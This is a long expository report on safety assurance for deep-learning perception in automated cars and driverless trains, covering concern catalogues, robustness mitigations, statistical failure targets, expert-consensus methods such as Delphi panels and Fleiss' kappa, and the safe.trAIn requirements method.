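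The metric is performance under corruption, which testers measure by altering images, for example with noise, blur or fog, and checking how well the network does on them. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* instead describes computing the largest perturbation that a network can tolerate while still detecting objects correctly. Average performance over many foggy images can be good even if the network misses a few pedestrians in the slightest haze, whereas measuring the tolerance for each image would reveal those cases.

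One of Hüger's two mitigations is AugMix, a training technique published in 2019. It applies several random chains of alterations to an image x, such as a rotation followed by a change of colour, and blends the results with the original:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢ·cᵢ(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is the image after the i-th chain, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and m determines how much of the original remains. Training on such blends exposes the network to many different altered images, most of which still look roughly natural. The developers then evaluated the network on 14 kinds of corruption that it had not seen in training. This matters because a network trained and tested on the same artificial fog might have learned only that effect. Hüger reports better robustness and generalisation, but gives no figures.

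The other mitigation is meant for adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to mislead the network. The alterations are often invisible to people. If a program breaks the image down into spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine detail, they leave conspicuous traces. Averages over 2,975 images showed similar traces for different types of attack. Developers can therefore calculate a filter in advance, called a Wiener filter, and apply it to every image before the network receives it. In its standard form, the filter multiplies each frequency f by

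G(f) = S(f) / (S(f) + N(f))

where S is the strength (power) of the clean image at that frequency and N that of the disturbance. Where the image is nine times as strong as the disturbance, the filter keeps 90% of the signal; where they are equally strong, it keeps half. An attacker who knows the filter could try to move the disturbance to frequencies that it lets through, so a test using only known attacks may overestimate the protection.

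The final step is evidence, which Hüger describes as the effectiveness of the measure, as shown by the metric. Valeo also worked on this step. Its final report includes an assessment diagram for a workstream called "Brittleness of DNNs", the same wording as Bosch's entry. It also tests Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, on a simplified argument about robustness.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in clear images and 70% in fog, and that AugMix raises the fog figure to 82%. This is good evidence that AugMix works, but it does not show that a car with this detector is safe in fog, because neither the concern nor the metric includes a minimum acceptable percentage.

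### What is known about the 80 mechanisms

In September 2021, nine months before the project ended, Hüger reported that the partners "developed and evaluated" about 80 mechanisms. Taken literally, this means that all of them had been evaluated, but the slides do not show which evaluations were finished or how many mechanisms passed their tests, and they give no results for the set as a whole. Their examples include Monte Carlo dropout, adversarial training, active learning (in which the developers choose the most informative images to label next) and compression methods designed to preserve robustness.

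Engineers from the project used a tool for exploring a detector's errors to plot the height of each pedestrian in an image against how well the detector had outlined that person. As expected, the detector generally outlined taller figures better, but it did badly on some of them. The engineers selected those points and found that several of the images showed people on bicycles. They could thus discover a possible weakness with cyclists without suspecting it beforehand, and then test for it.

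A full table of results, including the failures, would be valuable. A developer choosing a mitigation for brittleness needs to know which of the 80 failed or worked only on synthetic images at least as much as they need to know which ones exist.

### The completeness objection

A group at another research institute, Fraunhofer IESE, argued in 2021 that safety arguments of this type have two gaps. First, an argument that developers have dealt with every insufficiency works only if the list is complete, and nobody can show that it is. Second, there is no accepted way to get from a test result, such as having activated 95% of the network's neurons, to the claim that the car is safe enough.

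The objection applies directly to Willers and colleagues, who want developers to show that they have identified, understood and mitigated all relevant concerns. Rasmus Adler, a member of the Fraunhofer group, had led the 2019 literature study whose list of challenges Willers and colleagues considered unproven.

The group's alternative uses two separate arguments. The first is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Developers keep adding safety measures as long as the improvement is worth the cost, and they organise this work by the phases of the network's life, from specification to operation, instead of by a list of concerns. The second argument is that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a fixed target, which engineers might derive from the requirement that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers.

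Both lines are necessary. The best available sign recogniser might still misread one stop sign in 200, which could be the lowest error rate reasonably practicable and still be far too dangerous. Conversely, developers might meet an undemanding target and stop while further improvements are still reasonably practicable.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out the second line for a component that recognises stop signs. A missed sign counts as a failure if the component gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002, shown with 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, a simple average would allow 200 misses, but the confidence requirement allows fewer than 149. Even a component that missed nothing would need about 4,600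 test images to meet the target.

This assumes that the car never leaves the conditions represented in the test. A car approved for Germany might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its stop signs. Let q be the probability that the component is operating outside its intended scope. Since nobody can test everything out there, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that it always fails:

p ≤ p_test·(1 − q) + q

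Here p_test is the upper limit that the test supports for the failure probability. If q is 0.0005, p_test can be at most about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, which reduces the permitted number of misses from 148 to roughly 105. If q exceeds 0.002, no test result can meet the target.

Warnings, by contrast, lower the probability of an undetected failure. A component that misses one sign in 200 has a failure probability of 0.005, but if a monitor flags 60% of those misses, the probability of a miss without a warning is only 0.002. A network that fails the target alone might therefore meet it with a monitor, though the team would need extra margin for statistical uncertainty. Mitigations thus contribute to a figure that engineers can compare with a limit, and Hüger's brittleness example has no such figure.

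### How defenders of lists can reply

Abrecht and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but their article suggests some answers. One is that systems without DNNs also have unknown risks. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers must expect every automated driving system to meet situations that nobody foresaw, and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. No hazard list for a conventional system is provably complete either. This is a good defence of using a list, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with every entry.

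The project did not depend entirely on that claim. According to Fraunhofer IKS, another partner, one subproject was to establish whether and under what conditions the AI could meet its safety requirements, and to present the remaining risks openly where it could not. Engineers from the project also gave an example of a numerical criterion that required the detector to make a correct detection, with confidence above a set threshold, for 95% of inputs, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. A list of concerns can therefore be combined with thresholds, but these have to come from the vehicle's safety goals because the list cannot provide them.

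Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger claim that their five categories are comprehensive, and they could defend completeness more directly, because a weakness has to show in the network's response to inputs, its internal workings, its output or the resources it uses. That argument is reasonable for the network, but it does not cover testing. None of the five categories would prompt a team to look for wrong labels in its test set.

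The alternative can also be incomplete. Going through every phase of development ensures that no phase is missing, but a team can still overlook a measure within a phase. To argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, developers have to know what they could have done, and a catalogue of concerns and mitigations is an obvious place to look. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that the value of q also depends partly on expert judgement. The experts have to think of the ways a car might leave its intended scope, and they can forget one.

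Teams also need a list to judge the test result. Suppose the component misses 100 of the 100,000 stop signs, well within the limit of 148, but the annotators overlooked another 100 signs that were partly hidden behind branches, and the component misses all of those too. The true count is then 200 misses in 100,100 images, and the component fails. Kläs and colleagues include label quality in their framework. A team with only the target and the formula might not think to check the labels, but "labelling quality" is on Bosch's list and among Schwalbe's twelve.

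## Workshops, surveys and Delphi panels: recording and settling expert disagreement

Neither Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch nor the KI Absicherung partners published how their experts settled disagreements. Other groups have documented more of their procedure. Most of them asked about a broader subject than perception, so how they turned individual opinions into a published statement is more relevant here than their findings.

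### Six workshops and a questionnaire in Sweden

In the SMILE project, the Swedish research institute RISE worked with Volvo's truck and car companies and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. Researchers and industry engineers met once a month for six workshops on DNN perception. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) does not say how many people came or how the companies chose them. It acknowledges that the work put relevance to industry ahead of rigour, and that other researchers could not easily trace or repeat the process.

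The researchers gave everyone the same starting point, a camera that detects animals on the road. It can make two kinds of error, missing an animal or reporting one that isn't there. The participants wanted few errors of either kind, even at dusk or in rain. They called this "robustness", a word that came up in most of the discussions but often meant little more than "something you can trust".

Like earlier papers, the participants thought that ISO 26262 does not fit DNNs, and they expressed this as a set of open questions. One was whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets numerical targets. But hardware fails at random moments, whereas a network normally gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image. Another question was what test coverage means for a DNN. Testers of ordinary software try to exercise every branch of the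 code, but a typical DNN performs the same calculations on every image, so testers could run all of its code with a single photograph and learn almost nothing about what the network has learned. The participants also asked whether a DNN is a "unit" or a "component" in the standard's terms, and which accuracy metrics belong in its requirements.

These questions are better evidence than the abstract's claim that the workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes" the nature of DNNs. The paper's conclusion refers only to "certain process requirements", which is all the questions support. The confirmation was also not independent, because the researchers had discussed related papers with the participants and presented results from their literature review at the fourth and sixth workshops.

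For that review, Borg and colleagues started from 14 papers and followed citations backwards and forwards in four rounds. In each round, two researchers proposed papers and two others checked them against the criteria. The team ended up with 64 papers, but four pairs of entries in the published list share a reference number, so there may be nearer 60 different papers. Of the 64, 29 date from 2002 to 2007 and deal mainly with neural networks in flight controllers. Another 25 date from 2013 to 2016, when most of the work was about cars. The researchers tried to sort the challenges with an existing scheme, but it did not cover them all, so they created seven categories. One is "state-space explosion", the problem that a system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test.

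They then checked the results with an online questionnaire in July and August 2017. They invited their extended network and advertised in LinkedIn groups, so the respondents were a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. Of the 49 respondents, 20 worked in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Only 10 of the 49 thought their organisation was well prepared for machine learning in safety-critical systems. Respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution and probabilistic methods the least, whereas the academic papers had concentrated on formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods.

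One question was about a result of the review, that the solutions proposed in the reviewed papers most often address transparency, followed by state-space explosion. Sixteen people commented. Eight had expected something different, seven agreed and one did neither. Four authors coded the replies. Some of those who disagreed thought robustness or requirements more important, and one pointed to uncertain sensor data. Among those who agreed, an automotive researcher argued that a system nobody can analyse cannot meet a key requirement for safety.

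This is a fuller record of dissent than any of the catalogues provides. It could not have affected the result, because the result describes what researchers write about rather than what matters most. The respondents answered only once, so neither side could reply to the other.

Respondents rated robustness the most important challenge, and 29 of the 49 called it extremely important. Borg and colleagues warn that people may understand the term differently and call for a study of what the industry means by it. Without such a study, it is hard to know how far the 29 had the same challenge in mind.

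### From sticky notes to findings

Two experts can argue about whether an automated car needs a driver while thinking of different cars. To prevent this, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) agreed on terms at the outset. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, they call driving "assisted" when a system only helps the driver, "automated" when a person must be ready to take over, and "autonomous" when nobody has to be. The terms came from an earlier proposal by two of them. The article does not mention any objections to the terms, or say whether everyone at the workshop that began the study helped choose them.

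The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) held that workshop online on 29 and 30 March 2022. The article describes the participants as 21 academics. The workshop report, *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), lists 21 names, but six are JRC organisers, and only eight of the 15 invited speakers worked at universities. The other speakers included two accident investigators, a researcher from the supplier Valeo and officials from two German federal agencies. The organisers had chosen the speakers for their expertise in explainability, cybersecurity or fairness. In all, 36 people attended.

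Each of the 14 talks lasted half an hour, including discussion. Participants could add virtual sticky notes to a shared board, which had a row for each topic and a column for each talk. After each day's talks, they grouped the questions and "jointly agreed" on possible answers or on ways to find them. The organisers then analysed keywords and phrases in the notes. Kriston and colleagues do not describe a vote, a threshold for agreement or any answer that somebody opposed.

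The proceedings also summarise each talk, so readers can trace some findings back to a single person. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that edge cases (rare, difficult situations) may be different for human drivers and automated vehicles. The executive summary attributes this point to "experts" and says that the two "can be very different". The change is small, and Koopman is probably right, but someone who read only the summary would take his view for a collective judgement.

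In a more important case, the consultant Nick Reed argued that an automated car must sometimes break a traffic rule to be safer, and noted that industry and experts did not agree on this in their responses to a British consultation. The executive summary lists his argument among the main findings, almost word for word, but omits the disagreement.

Kriston and colleagues inferred a gap in the scientific literature because fairness attracted fewer notes than the other topics. Participants did give a reason to suspect such a gap, saying that too few data exist to assess whether these vehicles are fair. But the small number of notes could equally reflect the choice of speakers, since no talk had fairness as the main subject of its title.

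For the second stage, the JRC selected six experts to examine the topics in more depth, but did not publish its selection criteria. The experts are presumably the six speakers who wrote the 2024 article with the six organisers. The article's conclusions list challenges in security audits, explanation, data collection and ethical behaviour, but none specifically in fairness, which few people had discussed in the first stage either.

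### Counting papers instead of opinions

Counting papers is a more direct way to find a gap in the literature. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) did this in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* The "survey" in its subtitle is of publications, not experts. The five researchers, all at McMaster University in Canada, suspected that engineers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than anyone was studying whether this was safe.

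A search of 16 journals and conferences on safety, software engineering and machine learning from 2015 to 2020 found 140 relevant papers. Of these, 38 used machine learning in the design of a safety-critical system, 36 examined the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 used it as a tool for safety analysis. Some papers fell into two groups. The first two figures are nearly equal, which contradicted the suspicion that they would differ.

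The researchers thought this was "too good to be true" and added two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport. Both had published many papers on using machine learning in vehicles, but in six years one had published nothing on the safety of systems with machine learning components, and the other only a couple of papers.

The researchers added sources after an unwelcome result, which is risky, and they also changed the search. In the first 16 venues, a paper's title generally had to contain a word such as "safety" or "risk" as well as a machine learning term. At the two vehicle conferences, the machine learning term was enough, because the researchers considered safety inherent in the subject. This must have increased the number of papers found on using machine learning. It cannot explain why the search at these conferences found almost none on the safety of machine learning, because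 a broader search should have found more of those too.

A literature survey also involves judgement, since somebody has to decide which group each paper belongs to. Askarpour and colleagues do not report how many of them classified each paper or how they handled disagreements. People also still have to decide which safety problems deserve attention, because the count does not show this.

### How a Delphi study works

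The Delphi method is a way to put such questions to experts without gathering them in one room. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early experiment with it in 1963. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large recent Delphi study on AI in general, with enough detail for others to follow each step of the procedure.

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel by writing to people in a database of experts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing a self-nomination form, and using their professional networks. Candidates needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The final panel had 272 members from 37 countries. In the two channels where the researchers could track invitations, 163 of 826 people completed the survey.

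In the first round of a Delphi study, the experts answer separately and anonymously. A junior engineer's opinion counts as much as a famous professor's, and experts can change their answers later without embarrassment. In September 2025, one Delphi panel rated 24 risks, such as false information and cyberattacks, and its members could explain their ratings. They rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk.

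The organisers then return the results to the panel. In October, the experts received histograms of all the answers, with the reasons but without names, and could revise their own answers. This can resolve disagreements that are only misunderstandings, such as when two people have read a definition differently. It can also show the whole panel an argument that one person has thought of.

Further rounds repeat the process. Saeri and colleagues held a third and last one in November, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three.

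Finally, the organisers apply a rule for consensus, which they should set in advance so that they cannot choose one to suit the results. For ratings on a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to lie exactly on it. Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable the public is to some risk, and 65 answer 4, 20 answer 5, 8 answer 3 and 7 answer 2. The median is 4, with 65% of answers on it and 93% within one point, so this counts as consensus. If ten of the experts who answered 4 had answered 5 instead, it would not count, because only 55% of answers would be on the median.

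The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about the extremes. Part of the difference comes from the consensus rule. A median of 5 requires about half the experts to choose 5, which is already close to the 60% mark. A median of 3 can arise when only 20 out of 100 experts choose 3, if 40 choose 2 and 40 choose 4. The requirement that answers lie within one point of the median has the opposite effect, since it allows three possible answers around 3 but only two around 5.

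To rate the severity of harm, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and the researchers applied no threshold. This preserves differences that a single rating would hide. For example, an expert who is certain of level 3 and one who splits the points equally between levels 1 and 5 have the same average, but they would give very different advice. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, reports that for 18 of the 24 risks, experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if nobody takes additional measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

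Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why the experts still disagreed after three rounds. Better data could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but data alone could not settle who ought to deal with it, because that depends on values. On severity, the experts differed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, for which there is often no past record. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements but does not resolve them.

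Full reporting also reveals failures. One of the 24 items was risk to the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for harm to them. The researchers could tell from the comments that the experts had understood the question in different ways, and left the item out of the main charts. Without those comments, the ratings might have looked like a considered judgement that the risk was small.

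### The nearest Delphi study on driving

There appears to be no published Delphi study of safety concerns in driving perception, although a small one would be easy to miss. The closest is a master's thesis from Delft, *Opportunities and barriers for measuring traffic safety indicators* (Jansen, 2022). Jansen asked whether authorities could measure the safety of a road network with data from sensors in ordinary cars, for example by counting near misses. Of the 27 people Jansen invited from government, universities and industry, 16 completed the first round and 11 the second.

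Unlike the 272 experts, who rated a fixed list, this panel could add to its list. After the first round, several experts proposed driver distraction as a further indicator, and several named the public's willingness to share data as a further barrier. Jansen added both. A catalogue of safety concerns would need such a step so that its compilers can learn what they have overlooked. Because the panel had only two rounds, however, the experts rated the two additions only once and never saw each other's reasons.

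The panel reached consensus on 16 of 20 questions about indicators and 5 of 10 about barriers. Jansen kept the remaining items but marked them and treated them more cautiously. Experts still differed strongly on some items that counted as consensus. On whether the Dutch government's own safety indicators are sensitive enough, for example, the eleven scores ranged from 2 to 7 on a seven-point scale. Five experts also left between rounds, which makes the agreement harder to interpret, since a panel looks more united if the people with unusual views drop out.

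### An invented vote on four concerns

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Ten experts vote on whether to include four candidate concerns in a catalogue, and a concern needs 70% of the votes:

| Candidate concern | In favour | Against | Pairs of experts who agree (of 45) | Share of pairs, Pᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect labels | 9 | 1 | 36 | 0.80 | Included |
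| Brittleness | 8 | 2 | 29 | 0.64 | Included |
| Slow predictions | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.44 | Left out |
| Reliance on text instead of the camera | 2 | 8 | 29 | 0.64 | Left out |

The threshold admits two concerns. At 50% it would have admitted three, and at 90% only one.

Fleiss' kappa, named after the statistician Joseph Fleiss, measures how far the experts agree beyond what chance would produce. The first step is to find, for each concern i, the share of all pairs of experts who voted the same way. With n experts, of whom nᵢⱼ chose option j, this is

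Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

For incorrect labels, it gives (81 + 1 − 10) / 90 = 0.80. The average over the four concerns is P̄ = 0.633.

The second step is to work out how often pairs would agree by chance. Of the 40 votes, 24 were in favour, so the share is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". Two experts who voted at random in these proportions would agree with probability

Pₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

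Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that would be possible:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.633 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.24

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.24 is low. The two concerns on the list had clear majorities, but the panel disagreed widely overall.

Kappa can mislead when almost everyone gives the same answer. If all four concerns had received nine votes, the average agreement would be 0.80 and the chance agreement 0.82, so kappa would be about −0.11. A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance, even though every concern would easily pass the threshold. Kappa is high only when the experts agree on which concerns to accept and which to reject, and here they would have rejected none. A report on such a vote should therefore give the individual counts as well as a summary figure.

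With a small panel, whether a concern enters the catalogue also depends heavily on who happens to be invited. If 60% of all experts in the field supported a concern, and organisers drew ten of them at random, it would still receive seven or more votes about 38% of the time.

### When consensus is the wrong aim

The concern with two votes in the example describes a real weakness, as the grey-image test of route planners showed. Suppose only four of the ten experts have worked with such models, and the other six voted "no" because they had never seen the problem. The experts who know the subject are then split two to two, and counting the other six as opponents treats their ignorance as evidence against the concern. Letting experts answer "don't know", as Saeri and colleagues did for some questions, avoids this.

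A Delphi panel could do better still, because the two supporters could describe the experiment with grey images and the other eight would read about it before the next round. Several of the eight might then change their votes because of the experiment. But experts can also move towards the majority simply because they have seen it in the histogram. Organisers can check which happened if they keep the votes and reasons from every round.

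The costs of the two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Say that it costs 10,000 euros to investigate a concern that turns out to be redundant, and 10 million euros to recall cars because of one that the developers missed, leaving injuries aside. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability p that the concern is real, and that the investigation would prevent the recall, satisfies

p × 10,000,000 > 10,000

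which means any p above 0.1%. The figures are invented, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without making a 70% vote a sensible requirement. CV-HAZOP came closer to this calculation by letting a single expert put an entry on the list. Bosch's willingness to let concerns overlap also reflects a preference for some redundancy over a lost distinction.

Jansen's thesis shows that a strict rule of dropping items without consensus can remove important ones. The four most important barriers in its results were the law, the public's willingness, cybersecurity and carmakers' willingness. The experts did not reach consensus on the public's willingness or cybersecurity, so the rule would have removed both.

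The burden of a long list is a good reason to limit the work each entry requires, but not to delete concerns that only a minority supports. A thousand entries at 10,000 euros each would cost as much as the recall, and engineers who have to tick hundreds of irrelevant boxes may stop reading them properly. Compilers can add a concern on the basis of one well-argued case, and use the votes to decide which concerns a team should examine first. They can also print the votes and objections next to the entry, which would help a later team judge whether the objections apply to its own system.

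Agreement matters more for definitions and test procedures than for a catalogue of possible problems, which does not have to present a single view. If two suppliers measure "recall within braking distance" differently, a carmaker cannot compare their detectors, even if both definitions are reasonable. Standards committees also need agreement, because they have to publish a single text, and they settle disagreements by formal vote.

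### Who is not on the panel

A panel will miss any concern that none of its members know about, however its votes are counted. Borg and colleagues found evidence that a panel's make-up affects its results. In their survey, people who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency (rank correlation 0.61) and state-space explosion (0.54) as more important challenges. None of the 49 respondents considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it. A panel of machine learning researchers might well have ranked the challenges differently.

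The JRC's invited speakers included accident investigators, who know how automated systems fail in service, but nobody from a carmaker. Of the 272 Delphi experts, 79% came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts, so even a large panel may not be representative.

Those experts judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but being affected was not enough to meet the entry requirements. Similarly, none of the driving studies set out to recruit pedestrians, wheelchair users or the annotators who label the images. An annotator may know which objects colleagues routinely skip when they are short of time. A wheelchair user with no technical knowledge could tell a panel that a row of parked cars hides a seated person much more completely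 than a standing one, and engineers could turn that into a triggering condition and a set of test images.

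## From a list to requirements and risk ratings: a driverless train and a 2026 hazard analysis

A project team cannot tell from a catalogue entry such as "brittleness" how robust its own detector has to be, or whether to improve robustness before labels. The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method from researchers at Siemens and their partners, turns each concern into requirements that a system either meets or fails, so that a team can tell when it has done enough. To set priorities, a team can use hazard analysis, which carmakers have long used to rate malfunctions and which researchers applied to the weaknesses of perception networks in 2026.

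### The list behind the Landscape

Schnitzer and colleagues developed the method for a driverless regional train in the German project safe.trAIn. RailTarget reported that Siemens led the project, which had 17 partners and a budget of about 23 million euros. According to Fraunhofer, it ran from January 2022 to March 2025.

The starting point was an expanded version of Bosch's 2020 list. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) had collected 24 "AI hazards" from the literature, defined as underlying causes of an AI system's inability to maintain its intended function. ISO 26262 uses "hazard" for a potential source of harm that a malfunction causes, so the Landscape's word "concern" is less confusing.

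The 24 entries extend well beyond perception to include poor documentation, harm to privacy, data poisoning (an attacker adds malicious examples to the training set) and an inappropriate degree of automation. Each entry has one label for the stage of development at which it arises and another for its type. Procedural hazards such as "poor model design choices" have no numerical measures, unlike technical ones such as overfitting, so a developer has to write down the reasons for a choice and a second person reviews them.

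The 2023 trial applied the list to a network that detects faults in a power grid. The researchers simulated the decisions by interviewing the lead data scientist and a domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours. Discriminative data bias was excluded because the network's only data were voltages and currents. The interviews show that people can follow the procedure, but with only two participants and four hours, they are a weak test of whether it identifies the important concerns.

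### Four steps

The Landscape begins with the same kind of filtering. A team of AI specialists, safety engineers and people who know the application decides which concerns are relevant. "Problems with synthetic data", for example, matters only to a project that uses synthetic data. The team can also add concerns.

For the train, this produced 22 concerns, which *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) presents as a slightly modified version of the earlier list. The new list drops privacy, data poisoning and the degree of automation, and adds "integration issues". The removal of the degree of automation is easy to explain, since the project had already settled on a driverless train. Zeller and Schnitzer give no reasons for the changes, although *AI Hazard Management* requires a documented argument for every exclusion.

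The team then breaks each concern down into measurable parts. For incorrect labels, the train researchers set three goals: a sound labelling process, a check of how accurate the labels are and how much errors matter, and automatic detection of suspicious labels. The labelling process first needs a definition of each label, because one annotator might mark only the metal rails as "track" and another the whole track bed, and both would have followed the instruction to label the track.

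The "verifiable requirements" come next, and each must have a yes-or-no answer. One requires annotators to pass a test on the labelling guidelines. Another requires a human inspector to review more than x% of the labels. A third limits the difference in scores between two copies of the network, one trained on accurate labels and the other on deliberately corrupted ones. This difference measures how sensitive the network is to label errors, provided that both copies have the same architecture and training settings as the network the train will use.

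Finally, the team applies metrics and mitigations and repeats the cycle until the system meets every requirement. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend keeping the results in a table with a row for each combination of concern, stage, requirement and measure, so that an engineer can filter it to see, for example, everything due during data collection.

### Robustness on the track

The case study examines robustness for one component, the track detector, which is a segmentation network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Other components detect people and objects, and the system combines the results to determine whether something is in the train's way.

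Schnitzer and colleagues first separate deliberate attacks from natural disturbances. They exclude attacks because the project's risk analysis found it extremely unlikely that anybody would craft images to mislead the train. The requirement here is an argument approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways. Schnitzer and colleagues add that researchers still dispute the benefit of hardening networks against attacks. This is a weaker reason to exclude them, because doubts about a remedy don't reduce the danger.

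For natural disturbances, the description of the ODD yields six groups of conditions: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometrical changes to the image. The researchers propose a test set Dᵢ for each condition i, made for instance by altering the brightness and contrast of real images. The requirement is

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i

where PI is a performance indicator and vᵢ the threshold for that condition. The indicator for the track detector is intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the test images. It divides the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track by the number that either of them marks.

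Schnitzer and colleagues publish no values for these thresholds. The experts on the project have to set them, taking into account how likely and how severe each condition is. Invented numbers show how the requirement would work:

| Condition | Threshold | Mean IoU before retraining | Mean IoU after retraining on fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Low light | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
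| Fog | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Partial occlusion | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Before retraining, the detector averages 0.82 over the four conditions, but it fails because every condition has to pass. Retraining fixes fog but pushes low light just below its threshold, so the team has to repeat the process. Without the table, the team might have stopped once the fog images looked better.

A network could pass and still leave the train unsafe. Suppose a label contains 10,000 track pixels, and the network finds 9,000 of them and wrongly marks another 500. The IoU is 9,000/10,500, or 0.86. The 1,000 missing pixels do little harm if they lie along the edges of the rails, but if they are the far end of the track, where a person is standing, the system may conclude that the person is beside the track. Schnitzer and colleagues themselves warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence,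 and want the experts to discuss whether the evidence is adequate.

The remaining goal concerns conditions that nobody listed. The team searches for them in a "counterfactual analysis", builds a test set from the results and applies another threshold. As worded, the goal requires the analysis to show that there are no unknown weaknesses. A search can't show this, because if it finds nothing, the team may have looked in the wrong places.

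### What n signatures prove

Some concerns have no metric to compare with a threshold. For "poor model design choices", Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring that developers justify their choices and that at least n independent experts review and approve the reasons. The more critical the application, the larger n should be.

Meeting this requirement proves that a written justification exists and that n people accepted it, but not that the choice was right. The requirement still has some value, because a developer who must explain a loss function to outsiders will probably notice some mistakes while writing. The example also doesn't define "independent", which could mean independent of the developers, of the company or of one another.

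The words "at least" matter too. Suppose each expert would independently approve an unsafe design with a probability of 0.3. If the team asks three experts and needs all three to approve, the design passes with a probability of 0.3³, or about 3%. If the team asks ten and needs any three, the probability is 62%. Even three approvals out of three are weak evidence if the experts share a blind spot, because their errors then coincide and the probability moves back towards 30%. A team could reduce these risks by naming the reviewers in advance and recording every refusal with its reasons.

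### What the project could show by 2025

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. Eight of these depend mainly on reviews, documents and established development practice. The other five concerns turned out as follows:

| Concern | Outcome in the project |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | A theoretical argument, but no sufficient demonstration |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Not demonstrated; needs ways to find such cases and to detect unfamiliar scenes reliably |
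| Uncertainty | Not addressed |
| Data drift | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them to the train |
| Concept drift | Judged irrelevant |

Counting robustness among the 17 is generous. Its test images for bad light and weather are mostly altered photographs, which the researchers count as synthetic data. Unless someone can show that artificial fog affects the network as real fog does, a good score in artificial fog is little evidence that the train will perform well in real fog. The table of concerns lists robustness and synthetic data in separate rows, but the robustness result can only be as sound as the synthetic data used to test it.

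Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Zeller and Schnitzer rule it out because people, for example, will not evolve within the lifetime of a train.

The paper acknowledges that showing every concern is under control does not yield a probability of harm, and that information can get lost when a team splits an abstract concern into measurable goals. It also does not claim that the metrics in its case study are sufficient. This is much more modest than the position that critics of KI Absicherung's completeness argument attacked.

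A keynote from the same project, *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), gave 1% as the target probability of failure on demand for the whole system. A "demand" is an occasion when there is an obstacle, so this probability equals 1 minus recall. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, the team could accept at most four missed obstacles in 1,000 independent test scenarios. But recall ignores false alarms, so a train that braked all the time would score perfectly. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) therefore lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a separate safety goal.

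The target is meant to make the train about as safe as one with a driver, but experts disagree about how good drivers are. Thomas and Conrad cite a common assumption of one error per 1,000 hours, which would make the demands on perception rather strict. They contrast it with findings that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Presumably the train often cannot stop in time even when the driver sees the obstacle.

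Testing and certification bodies (the German TÜVs) prepared an assessment of the concept, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*. The assessment is an opinion on the approach, not permission to carry passengers. In a separate project called AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn have since run a driverless train on an open network, for deployment and stabling, according to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*. This shows that the technology can work but does not test the Landscape.

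### From rail to road

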